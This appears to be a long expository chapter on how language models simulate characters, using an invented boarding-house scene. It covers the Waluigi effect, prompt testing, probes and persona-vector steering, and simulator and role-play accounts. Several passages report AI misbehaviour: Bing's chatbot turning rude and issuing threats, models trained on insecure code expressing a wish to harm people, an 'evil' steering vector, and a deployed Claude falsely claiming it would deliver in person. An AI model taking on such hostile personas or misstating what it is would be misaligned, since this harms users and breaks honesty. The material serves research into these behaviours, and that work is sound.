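Loops can also lead to text about language models. *Janus' GPT Wrangling* reproduces a GPT-3 sample that got stuck on the word "and", then said that the essay was about how to use GPT-2. Much of the endlessly repeating text on the web was in discussions of GPT-2, so a page about GPT-2 is a good prediction after a loop. A guess about where such text usually comes from explains the mention of GPT-2 much better than self-report does, since the model was GPT-3.

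In a forum comment, janus takes the guess more seriously. On this view, the guess is still an inference about the model's real situation, and every public discussion of how these models go wrong helps later models guess correctly. The two positions are compatible, because a text can contain a correct conclusion about its origin without the model having special access to that fact.

Researchers can test separately whether a model responds differently to its own writing. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how spread out a model's next-token probabilities were while it read its own text and text by other models. The base version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 showed essentially no difference. After the first stage of tuning, the model became more certain when reading its own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's turn. A base model might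 recognize its writing in some way that doesn't affect its certainty, but the base model's result doesn't support the idea that the characters' remarks come from self-recognition.

According to the notes on GPT-4's base model, its text soon began to describe itself and the branching tool. The model sometimes generated complaints that the user had let it write gibberish, then ended the document. The user hadn't set out to select for this behaviour, but did select for interesting, consistent text, and acknowledges that doing so often produces the same behaviour.

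The repair is easy if the writer makes it early. Once the writer changes "phone" to "watch", the model has no record of the earlier word. If three pages already discuss the phone, the writer has to delete those pages too. A writer who likes the oddity can keep it and explain it immediately, for example by having the character wake up, before the model generates a different explanation.

### The Waluigi effect

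*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published in March 2023, claims that after someone has trained or prompted a language model to show a trait, it becomes easier to get the opposite trait from it. The name comes from Nintendo's games, where Waluigi is the crooked counterpart of the good-natured Luigi. In the post's example, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. Someone who read this on the first page of a novel might well suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants.

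The post gives several reasons to expect this. Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. A detailed description of a hero also provides most of the information needed to describe the villain, since the traits only need to be reversed. And plots need antagonists, who are often the hero's opposite.

It then conjectures that the change goes only one way. A secret villain can say everything a hero would, so a kind remark never rules out the villain, but one openly cruel act rules out the hero. Over a long enough conversation, the model should therefore end up playing the villain. It cites as evidence Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in published conversations turned rude and didn't become polite again.

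Commenters found the flaw in this argument. Suppose Luigi is always kind, Waluigi is kind half the time, and the two start out equally likely. Each kind line is evidence that the character is Luigi, and doubles the odds of it. After ten kind lines, the probability that the character is Waluigi is 1 in 1,025. The chance that a cruel line appears at all never exceeds 50%, however long the story runs.

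Others replied that a model's context window is limited. If it holds only the last ten lines, Waluigi's share never falls below 1 in 1,025, each new line has about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being cruel, and a cruel line will come eventually. The reply is correct, but it depends heavily on the size of the window. With 100 lines, the share falls to about 1 in 10³⁰, which is too small to matter in a story of any length. A real model may be less reliable at adding up many small pieces of evidence than at using one large piece, which would support the conjecture. The post's author conceded that the flip isn't inevitable, since a model can also get stuck elsewhere, for example repeating one word. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* adds that training a model to show a simple trait already common in the training data shouldn't make the opposite trait any easier to elicit.

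The main later support is mathematical. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats a model as a weighted combination of smaller agents and proves that, under this idealization, bringing out a benevolent persona induces an antagonistic one. It also proves that bringing out the bad persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the good one alone. The proofs don't establish how often characters flip in practice.

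Other experiments have found that tuned models drift towards niceness, as with the patient who cheered up, while base models write far more conflict than people do. A saintly character may therefore betray a friend only because the base model tends to write conflict. To distinguish this from the Waluigi effect, a writer could run the same scene with a saintly character and with an ordinary one, and count the betrayals. Only a higher count for the saintly character would support the Waluigi effect.

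Modest character descriptions are safer. The post warns that a character described as perfectly honest with an IQ of 9,000 will probably make stupid mistakes, because only bad fiction describes people that way. Adding that the story is definitely true doesn't help, since the model treats that sentence as part of the story. Actions are better evidence of a trait than adjectives, so a nurse's kindness is more convincing if she swaps shifts with a colleague she dislikes than if the prompt calls her kind.

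### A test routine

A single good continuation shows that a prompt can work. These five checks give an idea of how often it does.

1. Generate at least 20 continuations from the same prompt and settings, and count each fault. A fault that occurs in 10% of runs will show up at least once in 20 about 88% of the time. Even a clean set of 20 leaves room for a true rate of up to 14%.
2. Keep back several passages by the real speaker and measure how probable the model finds them after the prompt. For an invented character, write two or three short scenes and leave them out of the document.
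3. Ask questions whose answers the document settles, including one the character shouldn't be able to answer. The questions can come from a census taker or a nosy neighbour. Ask them on a separate branch in several different orders, then delete the branch.
4. Mix generated passages with real ones of similar length and subject, remove the names, and have someone who knows the author sort them. Include a third writer with a similar style. If the reader can't separate the third writer from the author, the test can't detect a poor imitation either.
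5. Repeat everything with a control prompt that keeps the setting and plot but removes the character's description and samples.

The order of the questions matters in the third check because each answer becomes part of the document. If Ada first says she has no children, her later account of Christmas will be consistent with that. An answer that changes when the questions are reordered came from the questioning rather than the prompt.

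The control is the check people most often skip. "The landlady" may be sharp about money even if the writer never describes her that way, because landladies in fiction usually are. If the held-out scenes are just as probable after the control, the model is writing a stock landlady and the description of Ada has added nothing.

### Why one judge's preference misleads

A common shortcut is to show a judge one human reply and one generated reply, and ask which is human. Judges who can't tell the two apart would pick the model 50% of the time. Kang and colleagues discuss a well-known case in which judges picked a GPT model as the human 70% of the time, which people took as a pass. The judges were detecting a real difference but mislabeling it, since reversing every verdict would have identified the human correctly 70% of the time.

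The difference may be a lack of variety. Suppose eight lodgers come down late to breakfast. Two apologize at length, one makes a joke, one blames the clock, and the rest mumble or say nothing. If the judge thinks the joke sounds most human, a model that jokes every time will be chosen over nearly all of the real lodgers when replies are compared one pair at a time. But if the judge saw all eight real replies beside the model's eight jokes, the repetition would show which set came from the model.

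Kang and colleagues therefore want classifiers that compare whole collections of replies and are retrained each time the generator changes. They also warn against giving such a classifier numbers that summarize only a text's meaning, since much of what makes a reply human is how the person says it. The same caution applies to their own MAUVE scores, which use such a summary. A writer need only give a reader eight generated passages and eight real ones as two sets and ask which set a person wrote.

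### One repair from start to finish

The prompts, the sample and the counts here are invented. The writer wants a breakfast scene in which Mr Lowe has lost his job and Ada hasn't found out:

> Ada Crimmond keeps a boarding house in Hull in 1931. She is mean with money and very lonely. She does not know that her lodger, Mr Lowe, lost his place at the bank on Friday.
>
> On Monday Mr Lowe came down to breakfast at ten to eight.

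The model continues:

> "I was sorry to hear about the bank," said Ada, and she gave him a second egg. "You can pay me when you're settled."
>
> "You're very kind," said Mr Lowe.
>
> "We must all be kind," said Ada, "in times like these."

The simulation of Ada has three faults. She knows her lodger's secret, which is that he is out of work, she gives him an egg, and she talks just like him. The writer starts with the earliest fault because the others may follow from it. For example, if Ada has heard that her lodger is out of work, she might well offer him an egg.

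In 20 runs, Ada mentions the lost job 12 times. The writer deletes the sentence about what she doesn't know and runs the prompt 20 more times. Ada never mentions the job, but she still gives something away in nine runs. So the deleted sentence made her mention the job, but her generosity has another cause. The prompt calls her mean but never shows her being stingy, and it includes no dialogue for either character.

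The revised prompt tells the scene from Ada's side:

> On Monday Mr Lowe came down at ten to eight in his bank collar, the same as ever. He paid for one egg, so Ada had boiled one egg.
>
> "There's your sandwiches for the bank," she said. "Fourpence, and you still owe me for Friday's."
>
> Mr Lowe said he was sorry, he was almost sure he had it, and he went through his pockets twice. Ada could have waited in the kitchen, but she pulled out the chair across from him and

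Ada now acts on her mistaken belief about the bank, so her next line can't easily show that she knows the truth. The egg and the fourpence establish the meanness, and the chair suggests that she wants company. Mr Lowe's apology gives him a different manner from hers.

The writer runs this version 20 times, then has a neighbour ask Ada on a separate branch what Mr Lowe does for a living. She should answer in the present tense. The most likely new fault is that she names a price every time she speaks, because her only line in the prompt is about money. If so, she needs a second line about something else, such as the weather or the state of Mr Lowe's collar.

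## What the model represents about the people it writes

The tests so far look only at the text a model produces. They can show that Ada Crimmond stays mean with money and doesn't know about Mr Lowe's job, but not how the model keeps her consistent. The model may represent a mean, lonely woman with a mistaken belief, or it may only be following nearby phrases about eggs and fourpence. Researchers investigate this by reading and altering a model's internal activations.

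### Andreas's hypothesis

In 2022, Andreas claimed that language models sometimes infer part of a writer's state of mind, and that what they infer then shapes the text. He divides that state into beliefs, desires and intentions, terms from a standard account of how agents act, and extends both claims to other people the text mentions. For example, Ada believes that Mr Lowe still works at the bank and she desires company, so she intends to keep him talking over breakfast.

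In the toy encyclopedia described earlier, a classifier could read the type of author from the network's internal state, which supports the claim that the network infers it. To test whether that state also affects what the network writes, Andreas set the starting state to its average for articles by A-type authors. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time, compared with 31% without this change.

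Andreas also discusses an experiment, published in 2017, in which Radford and colleagues trained an older kind of network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Holding that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write praise or complaints. Liking a product is about the simplest viewpoint a writer can have, but the network learned to represent it only because doing so helps predict the next piece of text.

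### What probes and steering can establish

Each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from these numbers. If it works on new texts, the activations contain information about the property in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it. A probe might also recognize Ada's scenes by the words "gas meter", so researchers need to compare it with a classifier trained only on the words.

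Steering tests whether activations cause a behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to them while the model generates text. If the text changes as predicted, activations of that kind can produce the behaviour. But the added numbers may push the model into a state it would never reach on its own, so successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally relies on the direction.

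Patching and ablation help test whether a model uses a particular part of its activations. Patching copies that part from one run into another, which shows what it contributes to the output. Ablation removes it from an otherwise ordinary run. If a behaviour then disappears, but removing a random part of the same size leaves it intact, the model was probably using the removed part.

### Persona vectors in base models

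A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers first extracted these vectors from instruction-tuned models by instructing the assistant to show the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to base models by replacing the instruction with a document about a man called Alex.

Each prompt begins with a description of Alex. In one, he intends to cause harm and enjoys other people's suffering, while in its opposite he has a strong ethical compass. The prompt then puts him in a hypothetical situation, such as finding his neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and the model continues the text from there. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations give 100 continuations for each side of a trait. GPT-4.1 mini scores every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence,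 and a program discards those that fail on either.

For each remaining continuation, the program averages the activations at one layer over all the generated tokens. It then averages these results over the continuations that show the trait (h̄⁺) and over those that show its opposite (h̄⁻), and subtracts:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

Anything the two sets have in common, such as the name Alex or the subject of wallets, largely cancels out. To steer the model, the program adds the vector to the activations h at that layer:

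h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖.

Here ‖v‖ is the vector's length and μ is the usual length of the activations at that layer, so c sets the strength of the push as a fraction of μ. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured the effect on 20 new situations, with ten continuations of each.

Researchers extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points during the training of OLMo-3-7B, a base model whose developers published intermediate copies. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector reached roughly its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one barely worked even at the end. The vectors also kept changing direction during training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

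Even so, vectors from early in pretraining could steer the instruction-tuned model towards the same traits, and vectors from later checkpoints did so more strongly. The traits therefore existed in some form before tuning, which mostly made them harder to bring out, especially in the stage that trains the model on preferences between answers.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the evil vector from dialogues and from short narratives. Without steering, the final base model's evil score was below 2. The table shows how many points each version of the vector added to that score.

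| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

All of these increases are statistically significant except the dialogue vector's effect on narration. They are modest on a 100-point scale, and individual scores varied widely, so steering probably left many continuations nearly unchanged and made a few very evil. The three vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, although each could steer text in the other formats. They also brought out different kinds of evil, so the model does not represent evil in a single fixed way. Steering with the dialogue vector, for example, produced more characters who justify harm by their ideals and very few who enjoy it.

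The main results held for Apertus-8B, a multilingual base model with different training data. Vectors worked as early as its first available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, and most could steer the tuned version. But evil vectors taken before 13 trillion tokens, most of the way through training, had almost no effect on the tuned version.

The vectors had formed by the 0.22% point and may have formed earlier, because the method only works once the model can write coherent sentences about Alex. The effect sizes also depend on the judge. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the vectors hardly changed, but the dialogue vector went from the weakest of the three on average to the strongest. The two models studied are also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

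For fiction, the method's more serious limitation is that it can't distinguish a cruel character from cruel text. It averages activations over every word of a continuation, whoever is speaking, and steering also affects every word. Adding the evil vector during the breakfast scene might make Mr Lowe and the narrator nasty as well as Ada. A fairer test would use scenes with one cruel and one kind character and check whether the activations match the vector more closely when the cruel character speaks.

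### Who believes what

Ada's mistaken belief about the bank is a harder case than her meanness, because the model has to keep it apart from the truth. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied a very small version of this problem, mostly in base models. In the text, a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. The model should then complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The order of the belief and the fact varied, so repeating the last colour would not work.

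In a related test, an observer sees one person paint a cup but misses another person repainting it. Three models with about 3 billion parameters could not reliably answer questions about what she believed, but three with 7 billion could. When the researchers changed which painter she had seen, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer to match in 99% of 200 cases.

Steele and colleagues used patching to find two separate components in the larger models, one of which holds the colour. Replacing it with the same component from a text about another colour changes the model's answers to questions about both Anna's belief and the facts. A component fitted to one kind of question had 87% to 95% as much control over the other kind, so nothing in this component marks a colour as Anna's belief.

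The other component acts at the end of the question and selects the colour the model gives. Steele and colleagues copied it from a passage about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour. In every test, the answer switched from the cup's true colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and the other object's colour never appeared. A separate component switched answers from the believed colour to the true one.

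They then removed these selectors from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief selector cut correct answers about Anna's belief from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality selector cut correct answers about the facts from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect. This is much stronger evidence than steering alone, because it shows that the model depends on these components even without steering.

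In the same study, a probe applied to the tuned Qwen2.5-7B's activations for each colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word described a belief or a fact. Yet the component that controls the colour at that word doesn't distinguish between the two. Someone using only the probe would probably have concluded that the model separates belief from reality there, but the part that selects the answer is at the end of the question.

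Anna's case involves one character's beliefs and the facts, while a novel has many characters with different beliefs. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests models on stories about two characters. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The paper studies three models, all instruction-tuned, with 14 to 405 billion parameters.

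These models label the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. At each drink, they store the labels of the character and container that go with it. When the question names a character and a container, the model uses their labels to find the right drink earlier in the text.

A patching experiment supports this account. Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct a story whose answer was "coffee", the second drink, and copied in activations from another story whose answer was "tea", the first drink. When they copied activations from the middle layers, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the story it was reading. The copied activations must therefore have carried the position of the answer, not the drink itself. When they copied from later layers, the model answered "tea".

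Prakash and colleagues used 80 examples that the model already answered correctly, so their results describe how it succeeds but don't measure how often. In both studies the stories are a few sentences long and the beliefs concern colours or drinks. The belief selector in the base models switches between belief and fact. The experiment doesn't show whether a similar component switches between Ada's belief and Mr Lowe's, or whether the model would preserve Ada's mistake over several pages in which everyone else discusses the bank.

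### Emotions without emotion words

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) asked whether models recognize emotion from a situation when no word names it. Keeman wrote 96 passages covering eight emotions. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a man's photograph and a small urn. Each emotion had passages on three subjects, so that a probe couldn't just learn that funerals mean grief, and matching neutral passages covered the same subjects.

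In three base models and their tuned versions, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes separated the emotional passages from the neutral ones perfectly. They were slightly worse at telling the eight emotions apart when the passages had no emotion words. Compared with passages that named the emotion, scores were 5% to 7% lower in the smallest models and 1% to 2% lower in the larger ones.

In this experiment, patching transferred much less about the emotion than the probes could read. Activations copied from a passage that named an emotion helped the model classify a passage without emotion words, but they helped about equally whichever emotion was named. They seem to have conveyed that an emotion was present, but not which one.

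Keeman also assigned one emotion to each passage, so the results don't show whether a model represents which character feels what. At breakfast, Mr Lowe is afraid that Ada will find out, and Ada is pleased to have company. A probe might detect both fear and pleasure in the scene without showing who feels which. Testing this would require pairs of scenes that have the same events and words but swap the two characters' feelings.

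### Reading the author

An author's identity is harder to test because almost everything on a page can be a clue to it. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) describes probes that separated each user's real writing from neutral text that a model generated for the same task. The probes scored above 0.85 in every layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the comparison text came from a machine, so the probes might have learned only to recognize human writing in general.

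*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows that this is a serious possibility. Laubrock gave six base models and their tuned versions German texts written by people and by AI systems, then compared what probes could read from the activations with the models' answers when asked who wrote each text. The table converts the results into the chance of ranking a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one, so guessing gives 50%. The probe figures are medians over base and tuned models, and the last column is the median for the base models.

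| Texts | Probe on activations | Classifier using word frequencies | Base models' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 83% | 89% | 44% |
| Newspaper segments | 97% | at least 99% | 51% |
| Textbook summaries | over 99% | at least 99% | 56% |

The activations clearly contain information about authorship, but most base models barely use it when asked who wrote a text. Gemma 3 12B's base model was among the exceptions, with about 88% accuracy on the textbook summaries. After tuning, the models' answers were even less accurate on average, although probes could still detect authorship well.

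The word-frequency results also show that the probes establish little about authors. Counting words worked as well as probing the activations of a large network. On chat messages, a probe on the model's initial representation of each word, before any layer had processed it, did about as well as one on the deeper layers. Probes trained on newspaper text ranked chat messages in the wrong order more often than not. They had probably learned what distinguishes human from AI journalism rather than a general idea of a human author.

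Laubrock then gave several copies of the OLMo 2 7B base model the same further training, except that some also saw about 2,000 news articles correctly labeled as written by a human or an AI. Those copies became better at judging newspaper and textbook texts and worse at judging chats, while the probes' readings of the texts changed little. The labeled articles had mainly changed how the models used what they represented to answer.

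Most of Laubrock's texts are private, so other researchers can't repeat the authorship tests. A second test used publicly available statements containing "not", such as a statement that an Indian city is not in China. Probes could detect almost perfectly whether these statements were true in every model. Several base models' answers did not reflect this, but this time tuning fixed them.

Neither study tested whether activations distinguish one human author from another. To show that a model represents a particular novelist, a probe would have to distinguish that novelist's writing from that of contemporaries, on topics absent from the probe's training data, more accurately than a word-frequency classifier. Identifying an author from a model's prediction loss, as described earlier, shows that the author's style affects prediction but not that the network has a compact representation of the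 person.

### Human characters and the assistant

If base models represent kinds of people, tuning may build the assistant from those representations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three tuned models to play 275 roles, including editors, jesters, ghosts and a hive. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over up to 1,200 answers, then looked for the main ways these averages differed. In all three models, the largest difference ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The assistant's normal activations were close to the consultants' end.

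The base version of Gemma 2 27B showed nearly the same main differences between characters when it read the role-playing answers. The tuned version had written those answers, so this shows that the base model distinguishes the characters when reading them, but not that it would write the same characters itself.

Lu and colleagues took the direction from the average role to the assistant in tuned models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The base models completed self-descriptions that began with phrases such as "My job is to". With steering, the speakers were more often therapists, consultants and other helpful human professionals, and less often had a religious or spiritual purpose.

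These results concern types of people. The main differences between roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar, but it could also include whatever distinguishes one consultant from another. Averaging over a thousand answers would remove those individual differences.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives behavioural evidence for the same connection. Its experiments train models further on short stories about people, with no AI characters. In one set of 8,000 stories, half feature a helpful adviser and half a dismissive one, with names and situations that vary from story to story. When told not to do something, the helpful advisers start talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows.

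After this training, the assistant in Kimi-K2.6 picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The experiment also swapped the bees and crows, so the difference doesn't come from one subject being easier to learn. When a system prompt told the assistant to be dismissive, it mostly took on the dismissive characters' habit. The same instruction triggers both habits, so simple word association can't explain why the habit that appears depends on the assistant's manner.

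The result largely held for DeepSeek-V3.1 Base after further training on the same stories. Example dialogues in the prompt made the speaker either helpful or dismissive and sarcastic, and each speaker tended to show the habit of the characters it resembled. The effect was much weaker when the stories were mixed with text resembling ordinary pretraining data.

Some resemblances are less obvious. In another experiment, the advisers differed only in which university's name appeared on their cups and clothing. GPT-4.1's assistant picked up a habit from characters linked to elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the others. The model may represent the assistant as similar to such people because both tend to sound like technical experts. In preliminary tests, habits did not transfer significantly more from AI characters than from human ones.

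*Story Imprinting* explains these results by similar internal states in the model. If the model's state just before a helpful character mentions bees resembles its state in a later conversation, it is more likely to mention bees there too. The study infers this similarity from behaviour without measuring activations, so it can't identify which features the states share. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test, using the tuned model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Story Imprinting*, that work shows that emotion directions taken from stories about human characters can predict and shift the assistant's preferences.

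The model also linked the bee habit to a type of person. The stories had no recurring hero, and a new helpful speaker picked up the habit without sharing a name or a past with any of the characters. This complicates the persona selection model, the view that tuning selects and refines one of the characters learned in pretraining, because probably none of those characters had a habit of discussing bees.

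### From a type to an individual

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. The same woman may write stiffly to her bank and warmly to her sister, but how she responds to each situation persists. The persona-vector experiments measure how strongly a single continuation shows a single trait, which is much simpler.

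Suppose Ada has a rival landlady, Nora Fitch, who is equally mean and lonely. Ada became mean after a lodger left owing her three months' rent, while Nora has been mean since childhood. A meanness vector would be about the same for both women, and steering against it should make both generous. A model that represents Ada as an individual should also write her reactions differently from Nora's. For example, if a new lodger asks to pay on Friday, Ada should be more alarmed than Nora, even when the scene doesn't mention the old debt.

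The table sets out what an experiment would have to show at each stage, and the closest evidence so far.

| Claim | Experiment that could support it | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | A probe that works on new subjects and does better than word counts | Keeman for emotion; Laubrock's authorship probes work on new subjects but do no better than word counts |
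| Changing it changes the text | Steering or patching | Moskvoretskii and colleagues for broad traits |
| The model normally uses it | Removing it from an ordinary run, with random removals for comparison | Steele and colleagues for belief and fact |
| It belongs to one character | Changing it for one character while the other stays the same | Prakash and colleagues for simple beliefs, in tuned models |
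| It represents a lasting individual | Separating two people with the same traits in later scenes, then swapping what separates them | None of these studies |

For the last row, a researcher could write 50 scenes each for Ada and Nora, covering the same range of subjects and leaving out their names. The researcher would train a probe on some of the scenes to tell the two women apart, test it on the rest, and then copy the part of the activations that distinguishes them from one of Ada's scenes into one of Nora's. If that part represents an individual, Nora should become alarmed about Friday's rent while remaining exactly as mean as before. If she only becomes meaner, the probe found another trait instead.

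Even success would not show where the continuity comes from. The belief experiments suggest that models often look up a fact in the earlier text when a question requires it, and Steele and colleagues say the model rereads the colour rather than keeping it in a dedicated store. Ada could seem like a lasting individual because her backstory remains in the prompt and the model looks it up when it is relevant. Alternatively, each new scene's activations could carry forward a summary of who she is.

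Blocking the model's access to the backstory could distinguish between these explanations. The model would first read Ada's backstory and three scenes that never mention the unpaid rent. As it wrote a fourth scene, a program would block access to the backstory's activations but not to those of the three scenes. For comparison, the model would also write the fourth scene after reading only the three scenes. If Ada is still alarmed about Friday's rent in the first case but not in the second, the scenes' activations must have carried information about her past that their words did not. If she behaves like any other landlady in both, the model was probably retrieving her past from the backstory whenever it was relevant.

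## What the behaviour shows: simulator, role-player or agent

Suppose a base model is given this prompt, with two people quarrelling and a narrator who knows more than either lets on:

> "You've had that window open again," said Ada Crimmond. "I'm not paying to heat Hull."
>
> "I was too warm," said Mr Lowe, who had slept in his coat.
>
> Neither of them had mentioned the letter yet, and

Ada wants an admission, Mr Lowe wants to avoid making one, and the narrator is in no hurry to settle the matter, but the same network writes all three. Researchers disagree about how to describe that network and about whether anything besides the characters has aims. The second disagreement mostly concerns assistants, because tuning could add goals that a base model never had.

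### The simulator account

In 2022 janus argued that a base model is a simulator and that the only agents are among the things it simulates. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern both good and bad students in an exam but don't pass or fail it. On this view, the schoolboy's faulty long division and Mr Lowe's lie about being warm are facts about the characters rather than the model.

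The case for this view rests on how pretraining works. Pretraining scores each prediction against existing text, which never includes the model's own output, so the score doesn't depend on what the prediction might lead to later. An agent that cared about accurate prediction would have reason to make its text easier to predict, or to resist being switched off, but pretraining rewards neither. Repetition loops do make text easier to predict, but a model can fall into them without having that aim.

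This is an argument about incentives, and a network could still acquire goals that its training never rewarded. Janus limits the claim to models that have actually learned to do what the training objective rewards.

If the account is right, the model should write Ada's defeat as readily as Mr Lowe's, and should stop writing about both characters if the text turns to the weather. A more capable model shouldn't make Mr Lowe a better liar unless the text suggests he is a good one.

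Some critics think "simulator" adds little to "next-token predictor". They would rather ask what the training data contains than rely on a general idea of simulating the world. Defenders reply that "simulator" also describes what the task requires. Because the training text comes from many writers with different aims, the model should behave like different agents in different contexts, whereas a model trained to copy one person would behave like that person. They also think the word helps people avoid treating a base model as a single agent with goals, or as a parrot that can't have learned anything about people or rooms.

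The reply defends "simulator" well as a guide to what to expect, but each continuation of the quarrel has the same probability under both descriptions. The critics' advice is more useful for predicting a particular detail. Whether the letter comes from a bank or a sweetheart depends on what people have written about boarding houses, and calling the model a simulator doesn't help anyone guess which.

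### Role-play and twenty questions

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and colleagues propose applying words such as "believes" and "wants" to the character a chatbot is playing. These words are the easiest way to describe a chatbot, but taken literally they exaggerate its likeness to a person. The paper focuses on base models that a prompt has turned into conversation partners.

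They also point out that the comparison with acting is limited, because an actor studies one part in advance, while the model is more like an improviser who has not yet settled on one of many possible characters. They call this range a superposition of simulacra, and it corresponds to the weighted list of possible speakers in the mixture formula.

Their best-known example is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person chooses the object at the start, but the model, they argue, just gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without choosing an object. When the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

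Suppose the answers have established that the object is metal, is kept in a kitchen and is smaller than a loaf. Over 100 regenerations of the final reply, the model names a spoon 50 times, a tin opener 30 times and a whisk 20 times. Everything the model computed before that reply is the same in each run. If it had chosen the spoon at the start and its answer depended on that choice, it should name the spoon nearly every time. These numbers are invented, and Shanahan and colleagues don't report how often the object changes.

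The test needs ordinary sampling, not greedy decoding. A program can also commit the model to an object by having it write the object down in hidden notes before the first question, as Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge.

The letter in the quarrel is a similar case. If ten continuations name ten different senders, nothing had determined who sent the letter. But a novelist who had written the same three lines might not have decided either. Regeneration can show that a detail was undecided, which is useful to know when planning a mystery, but it doesn't show what kind of thing wrote the text.

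The role-play view also accounts for three kinds of false statement. A model may make something up. It may play an honest character while its weights hold outdated information, as when a model trained before the 2022 World Cup final says that France are the champions. Or it may play a character who deceives, as when Mr Lowe says he was too warm. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the model itself neither believes nor lies in any of these cases, and that it has no "true authentic voice" beneath its characters. On their account, people who coaxed threats out of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had moved it into a different role rather than exposed what it was really like.

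They concede that this matters less once a chatbot can send email, because a threat does the same harm whether the sender wants something or is playing a character who does.

### The persona selection model

Both accounts so far were written with base models in mind. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to assistants. They largely agree with janus about base models, and like Andreas they think that writing characters means modelling what the characters believe and want. Their example is a story completed by the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a man gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he secretly wants the same job.

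Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches the model a distribution over characters. In their view, each example in later training is evidence about the character called the Assistant, and gives more weight to characters who would have responded that way. The result is still a distribution, so a prompt can shift it further. They also argue that the best way to predict what an assistant will do is to ask what this character would do.

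Much of the evidence comes from training that has surprisingly broad effects:

- Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests began to express a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, since complying with such a request isn't a sign of malice.
- A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states.
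- A model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German did so when told to be Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies.

Assistants also describe themselves as human when nobody has trained them to. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer. Evidence from inside the models, including the persona vectors, Assistant Axis and *Story Imprinting* results described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

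A critic can object that the persona selection theory would have fitted the opposite results just as well. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. If training on it had left assistants as friendly as before, the theory's proponents could have said that it predicted a careless but well-meaning Assistant.

An example with invented numbers shows when this objection works. Suppose the Assistant starts out with a 98% chance of being a careful programmer, who leaves a glaring security hole in 0.1% of programs, a 1.9% chance of being a careless one, who does so in 20%, and a 0.1% chance of being a saboteur, who does so in 80%.

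| Insecure programs seen | Careful | Careless | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 18% | 68% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 54% | 46% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 23% | 77% |

After one vulnerable program, carelessness is the better explanation, as the critic says. After three, sabotage is a much better explanation, because careless people don't make glaring mistakes every time. Every real training example contained a vulnerability, usually without any request for one. But the numbers depend on how blatant the vulnerabilities are, which the critic disputes, and the trained models were malicious only some of the time. The bird names are harder to explain away, since few modern writers use them. Predictions made before an experiment would be better evidence than either the vulnerable programs or the bird names.

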